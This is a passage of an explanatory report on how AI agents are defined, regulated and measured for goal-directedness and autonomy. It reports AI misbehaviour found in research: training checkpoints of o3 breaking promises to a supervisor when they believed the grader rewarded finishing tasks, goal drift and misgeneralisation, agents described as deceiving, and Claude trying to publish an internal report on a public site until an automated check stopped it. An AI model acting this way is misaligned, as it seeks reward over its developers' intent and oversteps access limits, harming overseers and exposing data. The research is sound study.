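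Osmond and Jego found no separate definition of AI agents in two older frameworks, the AI Risk Management Framework that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023 and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework of 2020. NIST's framework covers agents through its general definition of an AI system, which allows for varying levels of autonomy. Singapore's has a "human-out-of-the-loop" category for systems that execute decisions without human oversight. Build C with an unrestricted email tool would fall into this category, but so would many automated systems that aren't called agents.

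Several public definitions also require learning. The ICO describes agentic AI as able to "plan, reason, take actions and learn", and New South Wales government guidance says that an agent "adapts continuously through learning". Osmond and Jego object that the model inside an agent usually doesn't change during use. Instead, software retrieves stored text and adds it to the context, which looks like learning. If "learning" means a change in the model, these definitions exclude build C and most agents on sale. But if it means using earlier results, build C learns whenever it corrects a failed search. The definitions would be clearer if they specified which meaning applies.

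### One agent or several

The disagreement that matters most is whether a single agent with tools counts as agentic AI. The OECD and the EDPS reserve the term for several coordinated agents, as does *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, an academic review by Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025). Inria (2026), the French research institute for digital science, lists orchestrated collaboration between agents among the main characteristics in the definitions it reviews. Under the narrower definition, build D is agentic AI, but build C is only an AI agent.

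Sapkota and colleagues want separate terms because the two kinds of system need different designs and tests. A developer who confuses them might build several agents for a job that one could do, or give one agent a job that requires coordination. A single agent may invent facts or react badly to small changes in its instructions, and agents in a group can also interfere with each other's work or pass on errors. In build D, one worker might misread a certificate and report a valid policy as expired. If the orchestrator accepts the report, the error ends up in its summary and in a letter to the supplier. Testing the workers one at a time would not show whether the orchestrator catches such mistakes.

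Osmond and Jego call restricting the term "agentic AI" to systems with several agents a "categorical architectural error". They argue that a system is agentic because a model works in a loop and can use external tools, and that its capacity to cause harm depends on these features rather than on the number of models. In their view, one model that can run code and change a live database is therefore highly agentic, while a group of models that only exchange messages may have little effect on the world. They also reject the idea that autonomy comes in levels.

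They are right about harm, because build C can do much more damage if it has permission to send email and change the register than a version of build D whose workers can only read files. A safety rule that covered build D but exempted build C would make little sense.

But this doesn't show that the narrower usage is a technical mistake, because "agentic" has no settled technical meaning. As evidence that one agent is enough, Osmond and Jego cite Anthropic's description of tool use as the building blocks of agent behaviour. In that study, Anthropic had adopted a definition based on tools and was explaining why it could analyse individual tool calls. Its choice of definition doesn't settle what other people should mean by "agentic".

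The case for the narrower usage has a different weakness. Sapkota and colleagues give good reasons for distinguishing one agent from several, but the term "multi-agent system" has made that distinction for decades. Few people would guess from the words alone that an "AI agent" is not "agentic AI". The OECD also combines having several agents with long duration, open-ended conditions and light supervision, which don't always go together. For example, build D's four workers might finish a fixed set of 40 contracts sooner than build C would, even with an employee watching them throughout.

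Lassiter and Bent use "agentic" in another way, for the degree to which a system has the characteristics of an agent. In this sense, build C can be more or less agentic, and the number of agents matters only if it affects that degree. Anyone who needs to distinguish one agent from several can avoid the dispute over the word by stating the number.

### Four definitions applied to the four builds

The table applies four of these definitions to the contract check. Its verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording, because none of the four organisations has classified these builds.

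| Definition | A: script | B: workflow | C: agent loop | D: orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, practical guide | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent | Several agents |
| Anthropic, *Building effective agents* | Neither workflow nor agent | Workflow, and so an agentic system | Agent, and so an agentic system | Workflow by its outline, with agents as workers |
| OECD | Not an agent | Probably not an agent | AI agent, not agentic AI | Agentic AI |
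| ICO | Agent, not agentic AI | Agent; agentic AI doubtful | Agent and agentic AI | Agent and agentic AI |

All four definitions count build C as an agent. Willison's formula does too, and it agrees with OpenAI's definition on the other builds. Developers therefore agree fairly well on the central cases of "agent", and most of the difficulty comes from systems on either side of those cases and from the word "agentic".

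Build A is an agent only under the ICO's definition, which doesn't require AI. Build B is harder to classify. It satisfies a definition based on technology because it uses a language model to interpret contracts and write letters. But OpenAI and Anthropic require the model to control the steps, and in Build B it controls none of them. The OECD requires a system to act with some autonomy. The model's freedom to interpret a clause probably doesn't amount to that, because the code takes every action.

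Builds C and D differ most under the OECD's definition. If the company replaces one agent with an orchestrator and four workers, the OECD's label for the system changes from an AI agent to agentic AI, although the system's goal and access to files may stay the same. The ICO's label does not change.

### What EU law does without a definition

The EU's AI Act does not define "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) regard this as deliberate, because legislators chose to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture so that the definition would not need updating for every new design. The Act's definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), covers any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The system may adapt after deployment but does not have to.

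Builds B, C and D appear to meet this definition because they use a language model to generate dates or letters. Build A probably does not, since a programmer wrote all its rules and the script infers nothing. The legal boundary would then lie between builds A and B, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic start calling a system an agent only at build C. Calling a build a workflow or an agent doesn't change the company's duties under the Act.

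The European Commission says the Act's rules for AI systems apply to agents, as do its rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside an agent. These rules include bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. Further requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also influence whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, which gives its provider additional duties. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

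An agent's legal status depends far more on what it does than on what it is called. Nannini and colleagues name three variables: the domain, the type of external action, and whose rights the action affects. An agent that ranks job applicants falls into the high-risk category, while one that answers customers' questions usually doesn't, unless it feeds into decisions about matters such as credit or insurance. They therefore advise providers to start by listing all the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, instead of classifying its architecture.

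Osmond and Jego think that covering agents through general definitions leaves serious gaps. The Act relies on a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, but an agent generates its own steps, which they consider inherently unforeseeable. That claim is too strong, because a developer who cannot predict the order in which build C will open files can still often foresee, from its tools and permissions, the kinds of action it could take, as Osmond and Jego argue elsewhere in the paper. This is much harder when an agent can run arbitrary commands, because a short list of tools then permits a very wide range of actions.

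They have a stronger point about responsibility. The Act assigns duties to the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. A company that adds a loop to a freely available model and connects it to a live database has created much of the resulting risk. Osmond and Jego find no clear framework for assigning liability in such a case. Nannini and colleagues offer at least a partial answer. The model and the agent are regulated separately, so the model's developer has duties for the model, and whoever provides the agent has duties for the system. A company that builds and uses its own agent can be both provider and deployer.

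Osmond and Jego also warn that defining agentic AI only as systems of several agents would create a safe harbour for single agents. That would be a real danger if a law imposed duties only on "agentic AI". The AI Act doesn't, and Osmond and Jego acknowledge that the EDPS's description is not legally binding. For now, their warning applies mainly to future rules and to organisations that copy such definitions into their own policies.

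### What buyers receive

Contracts and advertisements have no shared definition like the one in Article 3(1), so the label can do more damage there. According to CSIS, vendors can call basic automation an "agent" to sell a modest tool as transformational, or call a powerful system that uses tools an "assistant" to avoid scrutiny. A buyer who asks only for "agentic capabilities" could receive a renamed chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than anyone in the organisation realises.

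Osmond and Jego give the example of the Bank of Singapore, which announced an agentic tool for writing reports on the sources of clients' wealth. The bank said such systems have "intelligent initiative" and can start tasks independently. According to Osmond and Jego, the tool does nothing until a relationship manager uploads documents. It may still be useful and may even contain an agent loop, but an employee provides the initiative that the bank attributes to the tool.

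Older labels cause similar problems. Darous points out that people use "conversational agent" for everything from the simplest chatbot to systems that operate other applications. Siri and Alexa were called "voice assistants" when they appeared, but people increasingly call comparable tools "conversational agents". The underlying technology has changed a great deal, but a buyer cannot tell from the new name how much more the product can do.

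The same confusion over definitions affects surveys of adoption. CSIS cites a survey across 116 countries in which 35% of organisations had begun to use agentic AI. Whether that 35% would include the company with the 40 contracts might depend on whether the company counted build B as agentic AI. The developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, did define agents for respondents, as requiring "minimal to no direct human intervention". According to PPC Land, about half of respondents used or planned to use agents in that sense. A developer whose coding agent waits for approval before every edit could reasonably have answered no.

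Unclear labels can also affect how people use a product after buying it. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which users were unsure what agents could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they didn't know how far the agent might go.

CSIS recommends that defence agencies require vendors to supply a sheet describing what each system can do. It also wants buyers to establish where the system fits into their work, what it can start without approval and who is responsible when it acts. The company could ask the same questions about its contract check. For build C, a useful answer would be that the model chooses which files to open, searches the register and saves drafts, and that an employee must send every letter. If the vendor later added an email tool, Anthropic and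 the ICO would still accept the label "agentic AI", but the company would need a new sheet.

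## Goal-directedness and how it is measured

Most of the definitions above require an agent to pursue a goal, but few explain how to tell whether a system is pursuing one. Build C's instructions state a goal, yet the model might ignore some of them and put little effort into following the rest. Several research groups have tried to measure goal-directedness, the degree to which a goal organises a system's behaviour. Most start from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance.

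### Predicting a system by its goals

Dennett distinguishes strategies for predicting what a thing will do. An observer can take the physical stance and work from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up, or take the intentional stance and treat the thing as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires govern its choices. Attributing a goal, like attributing a belief, is justified because it helps to predict behaviour.

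*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, while "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. A goal describes AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, better than a mechanism does. A mechanical description of its neural network would be mostly a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, even when the network merely reacts to the position without searching ahead.

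*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the stance involves no claim about what a system is like inside. This makes it convenient for people who study agents. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, uses words such as "deceive" to describe what the agents do. Critics object that describing a behaviour with a psychological word does not show that the agent has the mental state. *Trilemma* defends its wording by arguing that a goal inferred from the first half of a run usually makes the second half much easier to predict.

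### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a small grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a "device", it follows a fixed rule that links its next move to its last move and whatever is in front of it. If it is an "agent", it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. There are more than 10¹⁴ possible rules but only four goals. The calculation averages over all the rules to find how probable the observed moves are for a device, and over the goals and error rates to find how probable they are for an agent. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

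P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its moves had a probability of about 12 in a million under the agent description and 13 in a billion under the device description. Any particular sequence of moves is improbable, so only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Here it is about 940 to 1, which makes the probability that the triangle is an agent 0.999. When the triangle ran in circles, its moves were more than 200 million times as probable under the device description as under the agent description.

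The triangle could move inefficiently and still count as an agent. On one run it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, but the agent description still fit its path much better than the device description, because a simple rule was very unlikely to take it there. On another run it headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. This path looked more like a device's until the calculation allowed for occasional changes of goal.

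A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. The calculation could not have identified avoiding walls as its goal, because the only goals it considered were the four balloons. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on choices like this, and call it a subjective probability. This probability also doesn't measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. Random moves were rated 92% likely to be a device's, although neither the agent nor the device description predicted them well.

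### Better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The goal takes the form of a utility function *U*, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. A system can pursue a goal competently or clumsily, so MacDermott and colleagues construct a prediction for every level of success. Each is the most random pattern of behaviour that achieves that level, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision, the predictions have the form

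*p*<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β *U*(*a*, *s*)),

where *a* is the action and *s* the situation. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. MEG uses whichever β fits the system's behaviour best, and subtracts the score of a random guess among *n* actions:

MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[ln *p*<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*)] − ln(1/*n*).

Suppose that build C has two options for each supplier, to draft a letter or not, and that the better one depends on whether the insurance has expired. It picks the better option 90% of the time. The best-fitting prediction therefore gives that option a probability of 0.9, which requires β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 if the better option is worth 1 and the worse one 0. The average score of this prediction is

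0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325,

while a random guess scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Choosing by coin toss would give 0, and always choosing correctly would give 0.69, the maximum for two options.

Now suppose that a faulty version always picks the worse option. It writes to every supplier with valid insurance and to none whose insurance has expired. Its MEG is also 0.69, well above that of the version that is right 90% of the time, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. It is hard to get every case wrong without using the information needed to get them right. MacDermott and colleagues defend the high score by arguing that MEG reflects how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident. They also suggest a signed version, which is negative for any system that does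 worse than chance. The faulty version would then score −0.69.

Doubling every utility does not change MEG, because β halves to compensate. A system has zero MEG towards anything it cannot affect. An easy goal yields a lower score than a hard one, since many kinds of behaviour would achieve it. MacDermott and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulated world with a cliff, where the score of an optimal policy fell as they enlarged the target area. Scores also accumulate over decisions, so comparing the raw scores of a long task and a short one makes little sense. For example, forty independent letters at 90% accuracy would give 14.7 nats.

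The score also depends on the cases. Six of the company's 40 suppliers have expired insurance, so a program that never drafts a letter is right 34 times and scores 0.27 nats per decision. It would score much lower if most of the policies had expired. MacDermott and colleagues note that a goal can predict behaviour well in one set of circumstances only because it correlates with something else. They leave it to future work to separate such spurious goals from real ones by changing the circumstances.

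### Effort and ability

A low MEG can have two very different causes. If build C can't read scanned certificates, it will draft the wrong letters however hard it works at the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

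GD = (*R*<sub>achieved</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>) / (*R*<sub>possible</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>),

where *R* is the average result and *R*<sub>possible</sub> is what the same model would achieve by making full use of its capabilities.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, whose heights are random between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks chosen at random average 15.0 cm. The model's towers average 16.2 cm, but it measures blocks accurately enough to have averaged 17.0. Its score is

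(16.2 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0) = 0.6.

Someone who knew the exact heights would average 17.5 cm. The score does not penalise the model for that last half centimetre, because the shortfall comes from limited ability. A model that always picked the two shortest blocks would score below zero, so the formula avoids MEG's odd treatment of systematic failure.

*R*<sub>possible</sub> is difficult to find. Everitt and colleagues used Blocksworld, a simulated environment in which a model writes commands to measure and stack blocks. Each measurement has a random error, typically 10% of the block's height, but a model can repeat it, and averaging four measurements halves the typical error. They first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. Then they simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower. In each one, they added recorded errors to the true heights, picked the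 two blocks that seemed tallest, and calculated the tower's true height.

They applied the same approach to three other tasks. In the first, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted Wikipedia passages as a distraction. The third combined everything, including measuring the heights.

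The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None was clearly fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the gap may have been noise. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The larger task's longer context did not explain the decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

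More capable models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement, so its goal-directedness score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the formula measures something fairly stable about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its measured ability allowed.

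The method assumes that models work harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model takes too few measurements even when estimating a single height, Everitt and colleagues will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. They also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. The findings are therefore a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. Two models were already near the top of the scale in early 2025, so distinguishing current models would probably require harder tasks.

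### Looking inside the model

Even a model that uses all its abilities will make a bad move if it has misread the situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate wrong beliefs from weak pursuit of a goal by examining a model's internal activity as well as its moves. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. It had to reach a goal square in fully visible grids of up to 15 by 15 squares.

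The model made more wrong moves on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as moving right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

Then the researchers removed the door and left the key, which now served no purpose. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves, but 75% of them went towards the key. In another grid, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, and the model collected it in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate on this grid was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% without the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt was competing with an association from training, since in games a key usually means progress.

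The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activations as input, to find out how the model represented the grid. The best probe identified around 70% of cells correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, but was much less precise about walls. The researchers then compared the model's moves with the map decoded by the probe. Averaged over the different kinds of grid, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. Many errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

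This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Some wrong moves will match a slightly different map by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal on an open grid. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, perhaps because the decoding reduced imprecise information about position to a single cell. The probes also show only that the activations contain information about the grid, not that the model uses it. When the researchers altered activations in single layers at the input positions where the probes had found the map, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once, at other input positions.

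In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) regard a policy as goal-directed if it resembles one that is nearly optimal for a sparse reward, which only a few states or transitions provide. To extend this to language models, they trained copies of Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, either on every token of a text or on one or ten random tokens. A classifier could use the copies' activations to tell them apart, even on a new set of problems. This shows that the two kinds of training leave different traces, but it is much less clear that the difference amounts to goal-directedness, because training on fewer tokens doesn't obviously give a model more of a goal.

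### What behaviour leaves open

An old objection to all such measures is that any behaviour fits some goal. If build C skips contract 23, its goal could have been to read every contract except number 23. MacDermott and colleagues accept that, with no limit on the goals considered, every deterministic policy is maximally directed towards its own actions. They therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. Their remedy is to consider only goals that concern something other than the actions themselves, such as which suppliers end up with valid insurance. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to complicated goals, such as "every contract except number 23", which takes longer to state than "every contract". Both remedies exclude contrived goals, but the observer has to decide which outcomes to include or how heavily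 to penalise complexity.

A harder problem is that several sensible goals can fit the same behaviour. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that infers an agent's desires, beliefs and goals from its path, and notes that the first part of a path is compatible with several explanations. The system handles this by assuming that the agent has one goal from a fixed list and takes a nearly shortest route to it. The inference fails if the agent is highly irrational or trying to mislead.

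Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures of goal-directedness run into trouble under quite ordinary conditions. Many of their examples adapt one from MacDermott and colleagues, in which a mouse chooses whether to go towards a piece of cheese:

- *No cheese.* If the grid contains no cheese, every route is as good as any other, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. MEG is then zero whatever the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. On that reading the measure is working correctly, and the observer needs a grid with cheese in it.
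- *How specific the goal is.* The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. An observer can separate two of these goals by swapping the cheese for bread, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. This matters less in practice than in theory, because the company only needs to distinguish goals that would lead build C to treat some supplier differently.
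- *Two mice.* If each mouse's best move depends on the other's, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One can simplify it by treating the second mouse as a fixed part of the environment. That may be acceptable for two workers in build D who read separate contracts, but not for agents that adapt to each other.
- *Many internal forms.* Different networks can pursue the same goal through different internal machinery. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. They concede that the classifier may have been at fault. Arghal and colleagues did better by probing the activations of a single model on a known task, though a probe trained on one model may not work on another.

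Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score reflects how well a system fits the framework an observer uses to model it. They propose observing agents in realistic simulations instead. Dennett's approach does not assume that goal-directedness is independent of the observer, which weakens their challenge. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. Their objection does count against reporting a single score as a fixed property of a model without specifying the goal, environment and alternatives.

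### Goals from the prompt and goals from training

The Blocksworld scores concern only the goal in the prompt. A model may also have acquired goals in training. Everitt and colleagues point out that a goal of keeping answers short, for example, could conflict with taking many careful measurements. A low score might then reflect strong pursuit of a different goal. It is therefore important to distinguish how well a model sticks to a given goal from whether it acquired its own goals in training.

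*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent agents that were told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund and put under pressure to pursue something else. The agents mostly kept to the goal they were given, but pressure from the surrounding context could still make them drift from it. A model's general ability to rank its instructions by authority was a poor predictor of whether it would drift.

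*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) reports on models playing Risk, a board game of conquest. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its written plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude, 1.4% for Kimi and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. The average gain was 5.2 territories on turns with such a mention and 4.1 on other turns. Keeping the goal in view might help, but Gemini also mentioned the objective more often as it approached victory, so some of the difference may come from already being in a strong position. A model that rarely mentions the objective in its plans may still be pursuing it.

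Goals that an agent acquires in training are harder to measure, because training can reward two goals equally. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises this problem. If a training environment doesn't distinguish the intended goal from another, the agent may pursue the other goal in new environments while remaining just as capable. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

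One worrying possibility is that a language model aims to score well with the grader, the automated process that scores outputs during training, rather than to do what its developers intend. The two goals produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished them by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents implying the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should break the promise more often, and if it follows its developers, the second copy should.

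The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Early in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing tasks broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. Late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose overall, though more on some tests than on others.

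This is stronger evidence of an acquired goal than a score on one fixed task, because the experiment changed the model's belief about the grader and its behaviour changed accordingly. It does not show that the released o3, which had safety training, would behave the same way. It also does not show whether the tested model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

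A model's stated preferences are weaker evidence of goal-directedness. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, chose between pairs of outcomes, and each model's choices formed a consistent ranking. The researchers then asked the models for essays, translations and other texts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The researchers separately compared texts written with and without urging the models to do well. Judges preferred the texts written with the urging 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better and the judges could detect it.

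The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and a short writing task gives a model less room to pursue a goal than a long run with tools. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer a working goal from what a model says it prefers. The company would learn more about build C by varying the situation, for instance by checking whether the agent still searches the register when a quicker but less reliable source is available.

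## Autonomy and its levels

Most official definitions of an agent mention autonomy, but the word can mean at least three things. A system has independence if it acts without a person intervening. It has latitude if it can choose how to carry out a task. It has ends of its own if it decides which goals to pursue. In its working sense, autonomy means how far a system proceeds without human direction or approval, which includes independence and latitude but not ends of its own.

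Build A, the fixed script, is independent if it runs every night with nobody watching, but it has no latitude because a programmer chose every step. Build C has latitude even if an employee must approve each tool call, since the model still proposes which contract to open and what to search for. If the company drops the approvals, build C becomes independent as well, but it still doesn't set its own ends. It may take up the subgoal of finding a missing amendment, but only because that helps with the check the company asked for, and nothing in the loop makes it look for other work afterwards. Goals acquired in training, such as scoring well with a grader, are a harder case because a model may pursue them without being asked, even though it didn't choose them.

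An agent that can choose how to pursue a goal may act in surprising ways that look like a change of goal. The EDPS has warned that agentic AI might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data", and Osmond and Jego object that this treats software like an employee who reconsiders the job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an intermediate case. When an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and an automated check stopped it. The goal of sharing the report had not changed, but the new route would have exposed internal information. Osmond and Jego would blame missing access controls, but tighter controls would have helped only if somebody had thought of that route beforehand.

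### Grading by the user's role

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 for the remote operation of undersea equipment. The scale runs from a human doing everything to a computer deciding everything and ignoring the human. Parasuraman and colleagues later distinguished types of automation as well as levels, because a system can gather information automatically and still leave the decision to a person. The best-known scale today is the SAE standard for driving automation, which has shaped regulation and industry practice.

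For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without involving its user. They name each level after the user's role:

- operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request
- collaborator: both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over at any time
- consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences
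- approver: the agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential
- observer: the agent never asks, and the user can only watch and switch it off.

The paper's example keeps the model, the tools and the request the same while the user's role changes. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user browses while the agent suggests search queries. As a collaborator, the user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis, and as a consultant, the user comments on the agent's plan. When the user is an approver, the agent picks a report format and asks only for confirmation. As an observer, the user receives the finished report.

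Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They also distinguish it from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

The user in this scheme can be another AI system. In build D, the orchestrator is the workers' user, so a worker that keeps consulting the orchestrator has low autonomy even if no human is involved. Feng and colleagues expect a team of only operator-level agents to stall because every agent would be waiting for instructions. They also expect a team of observer-level agents to be hard to steer or debug.

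### Grading by control of the program

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade systems by how much of a program's flow the model determines. At the lowest level, a "simple processor", the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. A "router" chooses between branches that a developer has written. At the "tool call" level, the model picks a function and its inputs, and a "multi-step agent" also controls whether the program continues. A "fully autonomous agent" creates and runs new code.

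Build B is near the bottom of this scale. The version that sorts expired policies by urgency is a router. Build C is a multi-step agent. Suppose Build C also has a tool for emailing letters, and the company changes only which calls need approval. The placements below are inferences from the two papers' descriptions.

| Approval needed for | Employee's part | Feng and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues |
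|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | Approves or rejects each call | Low autonomy, but no role fits exactly | Multi-step agent |
| The plan, and findings at set points | Comments and requests changes | Consultant | Multi-step agent |
| Sending a letter | Approves or rejects each letter | Approver | Multi-step agent |
| Nothing | Reads a log and can switch the agent off | Observer | Multi-step agent |

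An arrangement in which the employee approves every call is hard to classify. Feng and colleagues give an agent that must consult its user before each action as an example of low autonomy, but a user who is an operator also does the planning, and here the model does it. Approval settings alone cannot make the employee an operator or collaborator. The company would have to change the interface so that the employee could plan the check or take over some of the contracts.

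The two scales can also rank systems in opposite orders, because Mitchell and colleagues mainly measure a system's latitude and Feng and colleagues its independence. A coding agent that asks before running each program it writes is at the top of the first scale and low on the second. Build B, which runs every night without supervision, is low on the first and high on the second. Neither scale measures whether a system sets its own goals.

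Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent operates. An evaluator would first run the agent on test tasks with no user involvement. If its success rate fell below a chosen threshold, a standby user would offer approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent passed. The agent's level would be set by the least involvement it needed to pass. This procedure doesn't quite separate autonomy from capability. A version of build C that never asks the user for anything, but misreads a third of the contracts, could fail the first round because of its errors, even though its developers designed it to work alone.

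Liu and colleagues use the user's role as one factor in setting a system's risk tier. A system is in the high tier if it operates at the observer level or scores high on any of twelve other measures, such as the reach of its actions or how hard they are to undo. If build C could permanently delete entries from the certificate register, it would be in the high tier even if an employee approved every letter.

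### How agents run in practice

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give agents in practice. It used data from Claude Code, its coding agent, because it could follow whole sessions there. It timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

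The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models. It suggests that the later fall may have come from the user base doubling between January and mid-February, and from people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Both can rise together because someone who approves each action beforehand has less reason to interrupt. Experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks, and since Claude Code then required approvals by default, some of the change may reflect people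 adjusting their settings.

Claude also limited its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the separate sample of tool calls from customers' systems, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure is probably too high.

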